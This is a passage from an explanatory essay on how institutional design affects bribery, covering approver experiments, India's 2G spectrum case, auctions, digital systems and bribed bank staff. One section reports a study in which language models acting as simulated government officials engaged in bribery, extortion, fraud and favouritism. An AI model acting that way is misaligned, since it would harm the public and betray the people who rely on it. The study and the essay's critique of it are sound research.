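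Horten's study is a student seminar paper. The 177 participants received snacks instead of money, and the harm to society consisted of tearing up a blank sheet of paper. Still, the result shows how a second approver can become much less useful without either approver becoming more corrupt. It also fits the results of *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019), which tested a second briber instead of a second approver. The two bribers had to agree before they could make an offer and, according to Horten, could not communicate. This rule had no effect when people played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. The setup resembles a company that requires two signatures on every payment more than a permit office with two officials.

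The officials in Schickora's experiment could block a deal but could not report each other. In a real office, an official who invites an honest colleague to share a bribe may end up in court, so a second approver also raises the chance of getting caught. Because the experiment leaves out this risk, it probably makes the second approver look worse than most real ones. Its results are a better guide to cases where the two approvers work as a team, discuss each case and expect to deal with the same applicant again.

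The officials in Munich also could not set their own prices, so the experiment does not test Cournot's prediction that independent approvers charge more in total than a single one.

### Rival officials

An applicant who can go elsewhere should have to pay less. Ryvkin and Serra (2020) tested this in *Corruption and competition among bureaucrats*, with officials who could demand extortive bribes for a licence. Each citizen first had to deal with one assigned official, but could later pay to search among several offices (*The Industrial Organization of Corruption*, a working version; Ryvkin and Serra, 2016). Competition significantly lowered the bribes that officials demanded, whether the two sides met once or repeatedly. It lowered them less when officials could talk before setting their demands, but the officials could not sustain collusion for long.

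Adding still more offices may not help. In *Is More Competition Always Better?* (Ryvkin and Serra, 2019), extra offices made no difference to bribes when visiting another office was expensive, and led to higher bribes when it was cheap. An earlier version, *Does competition among public officials reduce corruption?* (Ryvkin and Serra, 2014), describes the game, in which officials could demand up to 50 points on top of the licence fee. A citizen who refused could pay a fixed cost to try another office, but eventually had to get the licence somewhere.

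Peter Diamond showed in 1971 why rivalry can fail in such a market. If every office demands 30 points and visiting another costs 5, an official can demand 34 without losing any applicants, because going elsewhere would cost them 35. Every other official can do the same, so demands climb until they reach 50, however many offices there are. Rose-Ackerman expected bribes to stay below the cost of a second application, but that holds only if applicants think the next office may be honest.

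Diamond's argument explains why extra offices might have no effect on bribes, but not why they would raise them. One possible reason is that an official with many rivals has little chance of being the cheapest. The official may then stop trying to attract people who compare offices, and charge more to those who accept the first demand. Ryvkin and Serra found that extra sellers did not raise prices when they presented the same game as an ordinary market, and they attribute the difference to how people searched.

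By contrast, making visits cheaper lowered bribes when the number of offices stayed the same. A government could therefore do more by making it easy to apply elsewhere than by opening offices. Publishing what each office charges may also help, since Ryvkin, Serra and Tremewan (2017), in *I paid a bribe*, found that rivalry lowered bribes more when applicants could see what each official charged.

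### How well students stand in for officials

Ryvkin and Serra want to know whether a change in the rules raises or lowers bribery, and do not claim to measure how many people take bribes. They argue that experiments with students can show this even if officials are more or less corrupt than students. They cite two studies in support. In one, by Abigail Barr and Serra, undergraduates from more corrupt countries behaved more corruptly in a bribery game. In the other, Olivier Armantier and Amadou Boly ran a bribery experiment in Burkina Faso both in a laboratory and with people who did not know they were in a study. After adjustment for personal characteristics, the two groups were about equally willing to engage in bribery.

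Both studies make it more believable that the games capture something real, but neither tested a second or a rival approver. The stakes in the games were also small. Players earned about €17 on average in Bonn and about €14 in Munich, whereas the New York fire chiefs risked going to prison and losing well-paid jobs. We therefore cannot use the fall from 65% to 44% in Bonn to predict how officials would respond to a small risk of prison.

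Even the direction of an effect may change outside the laboratory if the game leaves out something important. A real briber can look for an official with a reputation for taking money, but the experimenters assigned players to each other at random. Colleagues in a permit office may be friends who protect each other or rivals eager to report each other, but Schickora's pairs were anonymous.

### Language models in government posts

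*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru, 2026) simulated governments in which language models played institutions such as a treasury, a parliament or a court. Each government had 21 to 28 of these agents, which could send messages and act within their powers. Another program passed on the messages and determined the results of the agents' actions. The study compared three structures. The one labelled "communist" concentrated power in a small executive, "socialist" combined an elected parliament with a planning commission and labour councils, and "us_federal" separated the branches of government.

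A third model, Gemini 3 Flash, then looked for corruption in 28,112 segments of the transcripts. A run counted as corrupt if at least one segment crossed a set threshold. The table gives the share of runs with what the researchers call core corruption, which includes bribery, extortion, theft, fraud and favouritism:

| Structure | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Communist | 75% | 10% |
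| Socialist | 30% | 0% |
| US federal | 42% | 60% |

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure generally mattered more than the model, except for models that were corrupt in nearly every run. The structure made a large difference to the recorded rate for both models in the table. But the two models did worst under different structures, so the results do not show that concentrated power is always worse than separated branches.

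The results for four small Qwen models also weaken the conclusion. Two of them were corrupt in nearly every run. Even without those two, the average corruption rate varied by 57 percentage points between models, from 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 80% for one of the Qwen models, but by only 21 points between structures. The researchers suggest that capable enough models overwhelm the effect of the structure, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average and is far more capable than any of these Qwen models.

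Each figure in the table comes from only 8 to 12 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had six corrupt runs out of ten under the federal structure, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The structures also differed in several ways at once, including the number of agents, their roles and the economy. Some GPT-5-mini runs without the political labels showed the same broad pattern, so the labels alone probably did not cause it.

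The judge is another source of error. In a sample of 200 segments that people also rated, the majority of raters agreed with 82% of its corruption flags, and it missed about a quarter of the segments they considered corrupt. The researchers infer that their corruption rates are, if anything, slightly too low. This may not be true for whole runs, because one false alarm can make an honest run count as corrupt. With about 150 segments in a run, wrongly flagging one honest segment in 200 would mark about half of all honest runs as corrupt.

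The published rates do not separate bribery from other kinds of corruption, and the simulated officials had no job, savings or freedom to lose. We can therefore learn little about human approvers from the simulation. It is more relevant to an organisation that wants to use a model as an approver, though newer models have replaced the two in the table. Such an organisation would need to test its own model under its own rules, with many more runs, and could include applicants who offer bribes.

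## Auctions in place of discretion after India's 2G spectrum case

Adding a second approver or a rival office still leaves officials to decide who gets a scarce licence. A government can avoid that decision by selling the licence to the highest bidder. In January 2008, India's telecom department instead gave out 122 mobile phone licences at a fixed price. A scandal followed, and the Supreme Court later cancelled all the licences.

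Mobile companies need radio frequencies, or spectrum, and each area has only enough for a limited number of companies. India had 22 licence regions, and a licence entitled its holder to spectrum for second-generation (2G) service, mainly digital calls. The number of subscribers grew from 6 million at the end of 2002 to 150 million at the end of 2006, but licences covering the whole country still sold at the 2001 price of 16.6 billion rupees (about $415 million). *The Impact of Corruption on Consumer Markets* (Sukhtankar, 2014) reports that 46 companies had submitted 575 applications by October 2007.

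The department, under the minister A. Raja, was supposed to grant licences first come, first served. In September 2007 it announced that it would accept applications until 1 October. On 10 January 2008 it changed the cut-off to 25 September, which excluded everyone who had applied after that date. At 2:45 that afternoon, it announced that applicants would keep their places in line only if they paid between 3:30 and 4:30. They also had to bring bank guarantees worth millions of dollars, so only companies that knew about the rule beforehand could comply. Seventeen companies got licences.

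### How the auditor calculated the loss

The Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), who audits India's government, concluded that 85 of the 122 licences had gone to companies that did not qualify. Some had misdescribed their main business, which might be property, and others had raised too little money from shareholders. CAG's *Issue of Licences and Allocation of 2G Spectrum* (2010) also estimated what the government could have earned. It used four different prices for a set of licences covering the whole country, and the table gives the results in billions of rupees:

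| Source of the price | Price of national coverage | Loss on the 122 licences | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction of 3G spectrum in 2010 | 168 | 1,025 | 1,766 |
| Telenor's purchase of shares in Unitech's mobile company | 91 | 404 | 696 |
| An offer by an applicant, S Tel | 88 | 390 | 674 |
| Etisalat's purchase of shares in Swan Telecom | 78 | 332 | 577 |

At the 3G price, for example, the 122 licences would have brought in 1,115 billion rupees. The government had collected 90 billion, so the loss was 1,025 billion. The total also includes losses on 35 approvals for licensed operators to use a second technology and on the spectrum that nine existing operators had received beyond their contracts. Newspapers usually quoted the highest total, 1.76 trillion rupees or about $44 billion, as the cost of the 2G scandal, but more than two fifths of it came from those two items rather than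 the 122 licences.

The 3G price is the hardest to defend. 3G networks could carry much more data and so earn more, and the 3G auction took place over two years after the 2G licences were issued. The auditor replied that India's telecom regulator considered the comparison fair because 2G networks had improved. But according to the telecom department, the regulator had recommended 3G prices only for spectrum beyond an operator's initial allotment, and was reconsidering even that.

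S Tel had offered 138 billion rupees over ten years, which the auditor discounted to a present value of 88 billion. The department objected that the offer came with unacceptable conditions and that S Tel had withdrawn it in 2010. The auditor answered that by then S Tel's competitors had their licences and the market was much more crowded.

The share sales seem to be better evidence because investors actually paid, but the value they imply for the licences depends on where the money went. The Norwegian company Telenor paid 61 billion rupees for 67% of Unitech's company, so the auditor valued the whole company at 91 billion and attributed nearly all of that to the licences. But the auditor also called the payment an "equity infusion". If all 61 billion went into the company to build a network, the company was worth only 30 billion before Telenor paid. That is still almost twice the licence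 fee, but it includes the value of whatever Unitech had already built.

The Hindu reported that a parliamentary committee called the auditor's calculations "untenable", partly because the foreign partners' money was meant for starting the service. Kapil Sibal, who succeeded Raja as minister, called the projected losses "utterly erroneous", while The Hindu reported that the auditor stood by them "100 per cent". The audit itself, however, described any estimate made in hindsight as "presumptive", and CAG concluded that the loss was undeniable but that its amount "could be debated". The government almost certainly sold the licences too cheaply, since companies with no telecoms experience could resell shares at a large profit within months, but the 1.76 trillion figure is probably far too high.

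### The cancelled licences and the acquittals

On 2 February 2012, India's Supreme Court cancelled all 122 licences and ordered the regulator to work out a new way of allocating them. Telenor had to bid for spectrum again, and Etisalat of the United Arab Emirates left India.

In the criminal case, however, a trial court acquitted Raja and all the other accused on 21 December 2017. The Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI), India's federal investigating agency, had accused Raja of favouring companies in return for money that went to a television channel. DNA (2018) reported that the CBI and a second agency, the Enforcement Directorate, had appealed against the acquittals.

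The appeal has moved slowly. The Delhi High Court admitted it only in March 2024, when a judge found that the CBI had made out a prima facie case, according to ThePrint's *Delhi HC admits CBI's appeal challenging acquittal of A Raja, others*. That step took 126 hearings instead of the usual three or four. The agency and the court's registry then spent more than six months arguing over how to digitise 18 trunks of documents. In February 2025, the CBI's lawyer told the court that the case was "ripe for hearing" (Rediff's *Appeal against 2G acquittals 'ripe for hearing', CBI tells HC* (2025)). On 12 February 2026, nobody appeared for the CBI when the final hearing was due to start, and the judge postponed it to 19 May. By then 17 judges had dealt with the appeal, according to The Pioneer's *HC upset over absence of CBI counsels in 2G scam appeal*. The court does not appear to have ruled since.

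The acquittals are compatible with the Supreme Court's decision, because the court could cancel the licences on the ground that the procedure was arbitrary, whereas prosecutors had to prove what each of the accused had done. The case is therefore strong evidence that officials changed the rules while giving out something very valuable, but it does not establish that anyone bribed them to do so.

### Resale and the effect on customers

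Sukhtankar asked whether mobile customers were worse off because ineligible companies got licences. The number of these licences varied by region, apparently because the armed forces used more of the spectrum in some regions than in others. Sukhtankar compared regions with many such licences to regions with few, looking at how service changed after January 2008 and up to December 2010, when the scandal was well under way.

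Regions where ineligible companies held more licences did no worse. The estimates for subscriber numbers were precise enough to rule out all but a tiny loss. Prices and minutes of use showed no consistent difference, although data were available only for four broad groups of regions. Call quality improved slightly more where more ineligible companies had licences. The results were similar when Sukhtankar instead counted the licences of companies whose chairmen the CBI had charged, although the later acquittals weaken that measure.

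Sukhtankar's explanation is that the licences changed hands. The rules forbade selling a licence, but an investor could buy shares in the company that held it. This way, 83 of the 122 licences ended up with other firms, including experienced operators such as Telenor and Etisalat. Ronald Coase argued in 1959 that if people can trade rights to spectrum, the rights will tend to reach whoever can use them best, regardless of who got them first. By contrast, India's earlier ban on reselling import licences made a bad allocation more likely to last.

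Resale does not always work this well. Sukhtankar quotes the economist Paul Milgrom, who observed that trading did not quickly correct the poor initial distribution of American mobile licences. Competition probably helped in India, where the average number of operators in a region rose from 6.6 to 12.2. With more rivals, a buyer who had overpaid for a licence could not easily pass the cost on to customers.

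The comparison also leaves out some possible harm. Every region had at least one ineligible licensee, and the department used the same procedure everywhere. If an auction would have brought better companies into the whole country, customers in all regions lost, and that loss would not show up in a comparison between regions. The auditor found that none of the six new companies had met its obligations to start service by the end of 2009, so the data cover only about a year in which they could have made much difference.

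Even if customers lost nothing, the public still lost money. Based on what later buyers paid, Sukhtankar estimates the loss at about $14.4 billion, but this estimate relies on the same share sales as the auditor's, so it has the same weakness. Resale can also make bribery more attractive, because a company can profit from a licence without knowing how to run a phone network.

### What an auction takes away from the approver

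Suppose a licence is worth $100 million to one firm, $90 million to a second and $60 million to a third, and the official fee is $20 million. An official who chooses the winner can ask the first firm for a bribe of up to $80 million. In an ascending (English) auction, the price rises until the second firm drops out at about $90 million. The first firm wins and gains about $10 million, and the official has no decision to sell. Most of the rent goes to the treasury, so firms also have less reason to spend money lobbying for the licence.

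But an official still decides who may bid, and that decision can be worth a bribe. If the official disqualifies the second firm, the price falls to $60 million and the first firm saves $30 million. If the official disqualifies both rivals, the first firm pays only the reserve price, the lowest bid the seller will accept. With a reserve of $20 million, it saves $70 million. India's telecom department similarly excluded applicants, though without an auction, when it moved the cut-off date and removed some who had met the announced deadline.

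A higher reserve price limits how much an official can save a firm by disqualifying its rivals. If the reserve in the example is $85 million, disqualifying both rivals saves the first firm only $5 million. But if the government sets it at $110 million, nobody buys the licence and it goes unused. India set its reserve too high in November 2012, when it auctioned some of the spectrum from the cancelled licences. The reserve for a block covering the whole country was 140 billion rupees, and nobody bid for Delhi or Mumbai. The sale raised 94 billion rupees, about a third of what the government had hoped for.

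### Land auctions in Chinese cities

An official may also be able to choose the kind of auction. In Chinese cities the state owns the land, and city land bureaus sell leases of 30 to 70 years to developers. The bureaus used to negotiate these sales in private, often at a tiny fraction of the market price. In 2002, the government banned negotiated sales and required public auctions, with a transition that ended in August 2004. Cai, Henderson and Zhang argue in *China's land market auctions* (2013) that corruption continued because officials could choose between two auction formats.

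One was the English auction. In the other, a two-stage auction, developers submitted rising bids over ten working days, and the bureau posted each bid as it arrived. If more than one developer was still competing at the end, the bureau held an English auction on the spot. If only one was left, that developer got the land. The paper's working version, Cai, Henderson and Zhang (2010), in *China's Land Market Auctions*, explains how a corrupt official could use the first stage:

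1. The official promises a developer special help, such as better roads to the site or permission to build more floor space than the rules allow.
2. The official tells this developer exactly when bidding will open, and may delay the paperwork that other developers need before they can bid.
3. The developer bids the reserve price the moment the auction opens.
4. Other developers take this as a sign that the bureau has already chosen a winner, and most stay away.

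Suppose a plot with a reserve price of $7 million is worth $10 million to developers who follow the building rules and $12 million to a favoured developer whom an official lets ignore them. The others know that the favoured developer can outbid them, so they have little reason to tie up a deposit of about 10% of the reserve price. The favoured developer gets the land for $7 million instead of about $10 million and could share the savings with the official, even though the bidding was honest and public.

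Cai and colleagues studied 2,302 land sales in 15 cities from 2003 to 2007, of which 28% were English auctions. In more than two thirds of the two-stage auctions, the opening bid was the only one. The cities would have earned at least 30% more from the land they sold in two-stage auctions if they had used English auctions, according to Microeconomic Insights' *A choice of auction type allows for corruption to persist*.

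Officials said they used two-stage auctions for plots that few developers wanted, because these were more likely to find a buyer that way. Such plots would sell at low prices and to a single bidder even without corruption. To test this explanation, Cai and colleagues used political factors that affected which format officials chose but should not have affected what the land was worth. They concluded that officials had sent the more desirable plots to two-stage auctions. Li (2019), in *Information and Corruption*, agrees that two-stage auctions are easier to corrupt, but finds that local governments tended to use them for low-value land. If Li is right, the cities probably lost less than 30%.

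The best evidence of special treatment is that buildings on land from two-stage auctions were more likely to exceed the legal limit on floor space, which low demand for the land would not explain. The researchers found this by matching 499 of the auctions to housing developments. The evidence is still indirect, because nobody observed a bribe. A government could remove the opportunity for special treatment by requiring English auctions for every plot, at the risk of more plots going unsold. In China, the land bureaus already had no control over the reserve price, which a separate committee set before the bureau chose the auction format.

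### Spectrum and licences that governments still assign

After the Supreme Court cancelled the 2G licences, India's government asked whether it now had to auction every natural resource. The court answered in an advisory opinion in September 2012 that the constitution does not require this. A government may choose another method to serve the public good, for example to supply poor people or develop a neglected region. But judges can strike down an arbitrary procedure, and giving scarce resources to profit-seeking companies without competition is likely to look arbitrary.

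India is now debating how to assign and price spectrum for satellite internet. The Telecommunications Act of 2023 made auctions the rule for spectrum but allowed the government to assign it administratively for certain uses, including satellite services. Reliance Jio, India's largest mobile operator, wanted an auction because companies such as Starlink could otherwise compete for its customers without having paid auction prices. Starlink and the government favoured administrative assignment. In May 2025, the regulator recommended charging satellite companies 4% of their revenue for spectrum assigned for up to five years, and mobile operators objected that this was too low. The regulator and the telecom department still disagreed over the charge at the end of 2025.

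The government's technical argument is reasonable, because several satellite operators can often use the same frequencies over the same area, so assigning them to one company need not exclude another. If there is no fixed quota and every qualifying company gets spectrum at a published price, officials have less rent to sell. The 2G applicants, by contrast, were competing for spectrum that could not serve them all. Officials who assign satellite spectrum can still cause costly delays, for instance by holding up one company's security clearance while its rival signs up customers.

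The United States has charged for approvals while keeping the power to refuse them. In August 2025, the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold to China in return for export licences. That December, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip there if the government got 25%. In January 2026, the government arranged to collect this share as a tariff on chips passing through the United States. The money goes to the treasury, so these payments are not bribes. But export controls exist to stop sales that would endanger national security, and a government that takes a share of each sale has a financial reason to approve some that it would otherwise refuse.

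## Digital systems in place of official discretion

A government cannot auction driving licences, because everyone who drives well enough should get one. It can still try to reduce officials' discretion by moving the work onto computers, in any of three ways. Applicants may submit their forms online instead of meeting the official. A system may record how long each case takes and show this to the official's superiors. Or software may make the decision. If a tax office accepts forms online but the same official judges them, the official still has discretion even though applicants no longer meet them.

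### Filing taxes without a visit

Small firms in Dushanbe, the capital of Tajikistan, used to take their tax declarations to an office and queue for checks and signatures. Each official handled a fixed group of firms, so they met often. In a 2013 World Bank survey, 32% of firms expected to give gifts when they met tax officials. The government introduced electronic filing in 2012, but only about 30% of firms registered, even after it dropped $80 in fees.

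In *Technology, Taxation, and Corruption*, Okunogbe and Pouliquen (2022) studied 1,498 firms that had been invited to tax training in late 2014. The organisers also registered a randomly chosen group of these firms for electronic filing, unless a firm objected. About a year later, 93% of this group had filed electronically, compared with about 60% of the others.

The help therefore led about a third of the firms to change how they filed, and the researchers attributed the differences between the groups to those firms. For example, firms that got the help spent an average of 1.6 fewer hours a month on taxes than the other firms. Dividing this by the share that switched gives a saving of 4.7 hours a month per switching firm, or 40% of the 12 hours that the other firms reported.

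Tax payments and bribes showed no clear change on average. But the tax authority gives companies a risk score for how likely they are to evade tax, and the results depended on it:

- Firms with high scores paid about twice as much tax when they filed electronically, an increase of roughly $3,680 a year.
- Firms with low scores seem to have paid about 40% less tax, although this estimate is imprecise. They also seem to have paid fewer bribes.

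Okunogbe and Pouliquen conclude that officials had been helping the high-risk firms underpay. Some owners said in interviews that officials had made them overpay to meet collection targets, which would explain why low-risk firms paid less once the visits stopped. But officials may also have known which firms were doing business and stopped them from declaring nothing, in which case some low-risk firms evaded more without the visits.

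The evidence on bribes is weaker. To avoid asking anyone to confess, the researchers used two versions of a list, only one of which included making unofficial payments to the tax authority. Firms said only how many items applied to them, and the difference between the average counts gives the share that paid. The estimated fall in that share was 59 percentage points for low-risk firms. A fall is believable, but not one that large, because only about 14% of such firms in the comparison groups appeared to have paid at all.

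Among the firms that got help with registration, 22% of those with high risk scores stopped filing electronically within six months, compared with 9% of those with low scores. The extra tax from high-risk firms fell by more than half in the second half of the year. Because the system was optional, a firm that gained from dealing with an official could go back to that official. The system was therefore better at protecting firms from extortion than at ending collusion.

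Colombia computerised import transactions at its 26 customs offices one after another between 2000 and 2005. In *The costs of bureaucracy and corruption at customs*, Laajaj, Eslava and Kinda (2023) compared computerised offices with those not yet computerised. Computerisation increased declared imports and tax collection, made clearance times more predictable, and reduced the number of corruption cases prosecuted. Some of the extra imports came from other offices, so the national gain was smaller than the gain at the computerised offices, but this shift suggests that importers preferred the new system.

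In the municipalities that these ports served, sales rose by 5.2% at manufacturers that imported goods and fell by 3.9% at those that did not import. An earlier version, *Corruption, Custom Reform and Firm Growth* (Laajaj, Eslava and Kinda, 2017), followed about 6,000 manufacturers and measured how much more the gap between importers and other firms widened where customs had been computerised than where it had not. Part of that difference may come from other firms' losses rather than importers' gains.

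The fall in prosecutions is weak evidence by itself, because officials may have found ways to take bribes that are harder to detect. Computers changed the paperwork as well as the meetings, so the study does not show how much of the fall came from less contact.

### Scorecards for land officials in Bangladesh

When land changes hands in Bangladesh, the new owner has to apply to update the official record. One junior civil servant in each subdistrict approves these applications and is supposed to decide within 45 working days. For *Information Systems, Service Delivery, and Corruption*, Mattsson (2025) ran an experiment with the government in 311 land offices, about 60% of the country's total. A computer system already recorded when each application arrived and when the office finished it, but the government had not used these dates to evaluate officials.

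Between September 2018 and March 2020, officials in 155 of the offices, chosen at random, received monthly scorecards. Each card showed how many applications the official had finished on time and how many were overdue. It also showed how both numbers ranked against those of the other offices, along with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Two of the official's superiors got copies.

The scorecards raised the share of applications finished on time by 6 percentage points and cut processing times by about 12%. To measure bribes, interviewers approached applicants outside 112 of the offices and phoned them about three months later. They asked what a person like the applicant would normally pay. The average answer was 6,718 taka ($80), compared with an official fee of $14.

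Bribes did not fall. The best estimate is that the scorecards raised them by 15%. That rise could be due to chance, but the data make a fall of more than 4% unlikely. The results also differed between offices that had been fast and slow at the start:

| Offices at the start | Finished on time without scorecards | Change in share finished on time | Change in typical bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower half | 42% | 11.5 points higher | no clear change |
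| Faster half | 69% | no clear change | 2,069 taka higher (38%) |

So bribes rose in offices where the service had not become faster. Mattsson suggests that officials limit the bribes they ask for because bribery damages their reputation. In this account, a good scorecard improves an official's reputation, so the official has less to fear from a complaint and asks for more. The explanation is plausible, but nobody measured the officials' reputations. Fast and slow offices may also have differed in other ways, and a gap this large between their changes in bribes would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

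A simpler reason bribes survived is that officials could still refuse applications. On average, applicants said they would pay 2,189 taka to get a decision within seven days, about a third of the typical bribe. When asked why people paid, 65% gave answers like "to get the work done" and only 12% mentioned speed. Owners estimated that their plots were worth about $22,500 on average, so they had far more to lose from a refusal than from a delay.

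### Driving tests scored by a phone

Software can make a decision in place of an official when it can measure what the rule requires. Microsoft's *HAMS* describes a system from the company's research lab in India that scores driving tests with a smartphone mounted on the windscreen. The applicant drives around a track with no examiner in the car. The system checks that the driver is the registered applicant, wears a seat belt and looks in the mirrors before changing lanes. It also traces the car's path during exercises such as parallel parking, and produces a result with video evidence within minutes.

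The licensing office in Dehradun, in northern India, began using the system in July 2019. By February 2021 it had run more than 10,000 automated tests, and 54% of applicants passed, compared with over 90% under human examiners.

The software may be stricter about some skills than an honest examiner would be, so the fall in passes does not show how many earlier passes came from bribes. The company also did not report whether licensed drivers had fewer accidents. In the Delhi experiment, examiners passed good and bad drivers at similar rates. A surprise test like the one used there could show whether the software tells them apart better.

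The contrast was even larger in the Indian state of Punjab, according to a road-safety campaigner quoted in Lokmat Times' *Road safety expert picks holes in Punjab's automated driving test tendering*. He or she said 40% of applicants passed at a HAMS pilot in Mohali, compared with 99% in the rest of the state. Yet Punjab already had 32 automated test tracks. In 2025 the state's anti-corruption police raided licensing offices and test centres, registered 16 cases and arrested 24 people, including private agents and some government employees, according to The Tribune. Investigators said agents had taken bribes and found several ways around the automated test.

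CAG, the national auditor, inspected four of the tracks and found no face-recognition cameras to verify who was driving. Staff at such a track no longer judge the driving, but without that check they can still let a good driver take the test under somebody else's name, much as technicians in Mexico City tested clean cars under dirty cars' plate numbers.

### Random assignment and how it failed in Madagascar

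Many offices use software only to assign cases to officials. If the assignment is random, an applicant cannot pick an official known to take bribes. Suppose 4 of 16 customs inspectors are corrupt. An importer who declares too low a value saves $3,000 after the bribe if the inspector is corrupt, but pays a $2,000 fine if the inspector is honest. Cheating gains the importer $3,000 if they can choose the inspector, but loses them $750 on average if assignment is random. Random assignment does much less to prevent extortion, since a corrupt inspector can demand money from any importer they are assigned.

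More than 100 customs agencies use software that by default assigns declarations to inspectors at random, after allowing for their workloads. *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2023; method detailed in the 2021 working version) tested whether random assignment worked at Toamasina, Madagascar's main port. About 16 inspectors at a time dealt with 46 main brokers, who handle the paperwork for importers. Inspectors earned about $11,000 a year, 21 times the country's average income per person, plus a share of the fines they issued. This high pay did not make them fear dismissal, since only 6% of inspectors in a survey said that unethical conduct was punished.

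The researchers looked for pairs of inspectors and brokers who met too often:

1. They calculated what share of all declarations each inspector handled in a half-year. If an inspector handled 8%, she should have handled about 8% of every broker's declarations.
2. They compared this with what she actually handled for each broker. A broker with 173 declarations should have sent her about 14. If she got 50, she handled 21 percentage points too many.
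3. They simulated random assignment thousands of times to see how large a gap could arise by luck. In this example, she would get more than 23 less than 1% of the time.

Between January 2015 and November 2017, about 10% of declarations came from pairs who met more often than chance could explain. Two groups of imports served as a check because nobody in them had much reason to choose an inspector. Such pairs accounted for no declarations among untaxed goods and only 1% among imports by trusted firms that skipped inspection.

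Chalendard and colleagues also examined the declarations, because a suspicious pairing could have an innocent cause. The further the pairings between an inspector and a broker exceeded the expected share, the higher the tax rates on the goods and the lower the declared prices. Where the excess was 10 percentage points larger, the inspector cleared the goods about 20% faster and was 2.8 percentage points less likely to record fraud, when the average rate of recorded fraud was only 8%. The pattern remained after they adjusted for the inspector's workload and how often she had dealt with the broker before.

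Most of the manipulation came from the computer department. The port manager could override the system and reassign a declaration to another inspector, for instance when someone was ill, but did this for only 6% of declarations. The software's assignments were already skewed, and the manager's changes skewed them further. An outside auditor noticed that somebody used the system's administrator account several times a day, although such accounts are normally used for only a few major changes a year. The auditor also saw long queues outside the office of the head of the computer department, who would not normally deal with customers.

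Chalendard and colleagues estimate that the suspicious declarations would have brought in 26% more tax if inspectors had treated them like the others. They put the loss at about $2,960 per declaration, which adds up to 3% of all the taxes collected at the port. In a typical half-year, two inspectors accounted for 55% of the losses, and three brokers accounted for half.

The inspectors who cost the state the most would have scored well on an evaluation based on revenue. They collected more tax per declaration than their colleagues because the manipulation gave them the most valuable shipments.

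The estimates are indirect, since nobody observed a bribe, and the true value of the goods is uncertain. The method also misses any bribe to an inspector whom the software chose at random. If every inspector had been equally corrupt, brokers would have had no reason to choose a particular one, and the test would not have detected the corruption.

### What happened when an outside company took over

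After seeing the early results, the head of customs punished several inspectors and suspended the head of the computer department. From 18 November 2017, an outside company, GasyNet, assigned the declarations with its own software, and suspicious pairings almost disappeared.

They came back about four months later. Customs computer staff had apparently learned to switch off the automatic notification GasyNet received for each new declaration. A broker who registered a declaration while notifications were off could then get the usual inspector. In the year after the change, 1,275 of 17,736 declarations, or 7%, never reached GasyNet. Some of these came from honest brokers who happened to register while notifications were off.

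GasyNet found the missing declarations by comparing its own list with the list of goods that had cleared customs. Among the declarations that GasyNet did assign, suspicious pairings stayed rare and showed no sign of favourable treatment, so the earlier pattern is hard to explain except by manipulation. The new trick still cost an estimated 2.6% of tax revenue, close to the original loss. Without the manipulation, the average manipulated declaration would have brought in more than twice as much tax.

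The outside company took away customs staff's power to choose the inspector, but staff still controlled which cases reached the company. As in Shleifer and Vishny's model of theft from the state, neither importers nor inspectors had a reason to report the arrangement. Improved computer systems eventually stopped the manipulation.

### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister for public procurement. Diella had begun as a virtual assistant that helped people get documents on the government's website. Rama said it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders and make them free of corruption.

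It is unclear how much Diella, Albania's virtual minister against corruption, has taken over from officials. Gazeta Telegraf's *Pengmarrje dhe ryshfete në kuti vere*, which summarises an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of journalists, still refers to Albania's plans to use Diella against corruption. It also reports that prosecutors have opened a major investigation into AKSHI, the state agency that developed Diella. The allegations include rigged tenders and cooperation with a criminal group, according to 24 Orë's *"Diella", ministrja virtuale kundër korrupsionit*. Sula (2026) calls Diella a smokescreen for a plan to embezzle money in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*.

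The allegations concern tenders, and these accounts include no claim that anyone tampered with Diella to pick a winner. But as with an auction, officials still decide what the government buys and which firms may bid, even if the system scores every bid fairly. If an official writes a requirement that only one company can meet, the software will choose that company. Whoever runs the system may also be able to change its settings or hold back bids, as customs staff in Madagascar held back declarations.

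The investigation was still open in September 2026, a year after Diella's appointment, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

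## Criminal cases of bribed staff in automated systems

At Madagascar's main port, software assigned the customs declarations, but a few people could override it. Many private companies work in a similar way. A bank or an online marketplace handles too many transactions for people to check each one, so software processes most of them and employees step in when something goes wrong, such as an honest customer's card not working. Criminals have bribed such employees at TD Bank and Amazon, and allegedly at Meta. None of these employees was approving an action proposed by an AI system, but their cases are the closest existing parallels, and the court documents show the prices some of them charged.

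### How a bank divides the work

American banks must watch for money laundering, in which criminals move money through accounts to hide where it came from. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A* (2024), the charging document in a case where the bank pleaded guilty, describes how software and people share this work:

1. Software compares transactions with a set of rules. One rule might look for business accounts that receive a lot of cash.
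2. If a transaction fits a rule, the software raises an alert. An analyst then decides whether to investigate further or report it to the Treasury.
3. Branch employees report what the software cannot see, such as a customer who refuses to show identification.
4. For every cash transaction above $10,000, the bank must also file a report naming the person who carried it out.

Branch employees also open accounts, issue debit cards and unblock them. A corrupt employee can therefore help a criminal by doing something, such as unblocking a card, or by leaving a name out of a report.

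### Gift cards for moving $474 million

Between January 2018 and February 2021, a money launderer named Da Ying Sze moved about $474 million through TD Bank. Sze and his associates deposited cash at branches, sometimes over $1 million in a day, into accounts in other people's names. They then moved the money out through bank checks and wire transfers. Sze gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards, which he said were meant to keep them processing his transactions.

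In July 2020, Sze handled a $372,000 cash transaction at a Manhattan branch while the account's owner sat in the background. The branch's report named the account holders but left out Sze. The bank filed 564 reports with this omission, covering about $413 million. Bribes probably don't explain all of them, because the bank's form filled in the account holder's details automatically.

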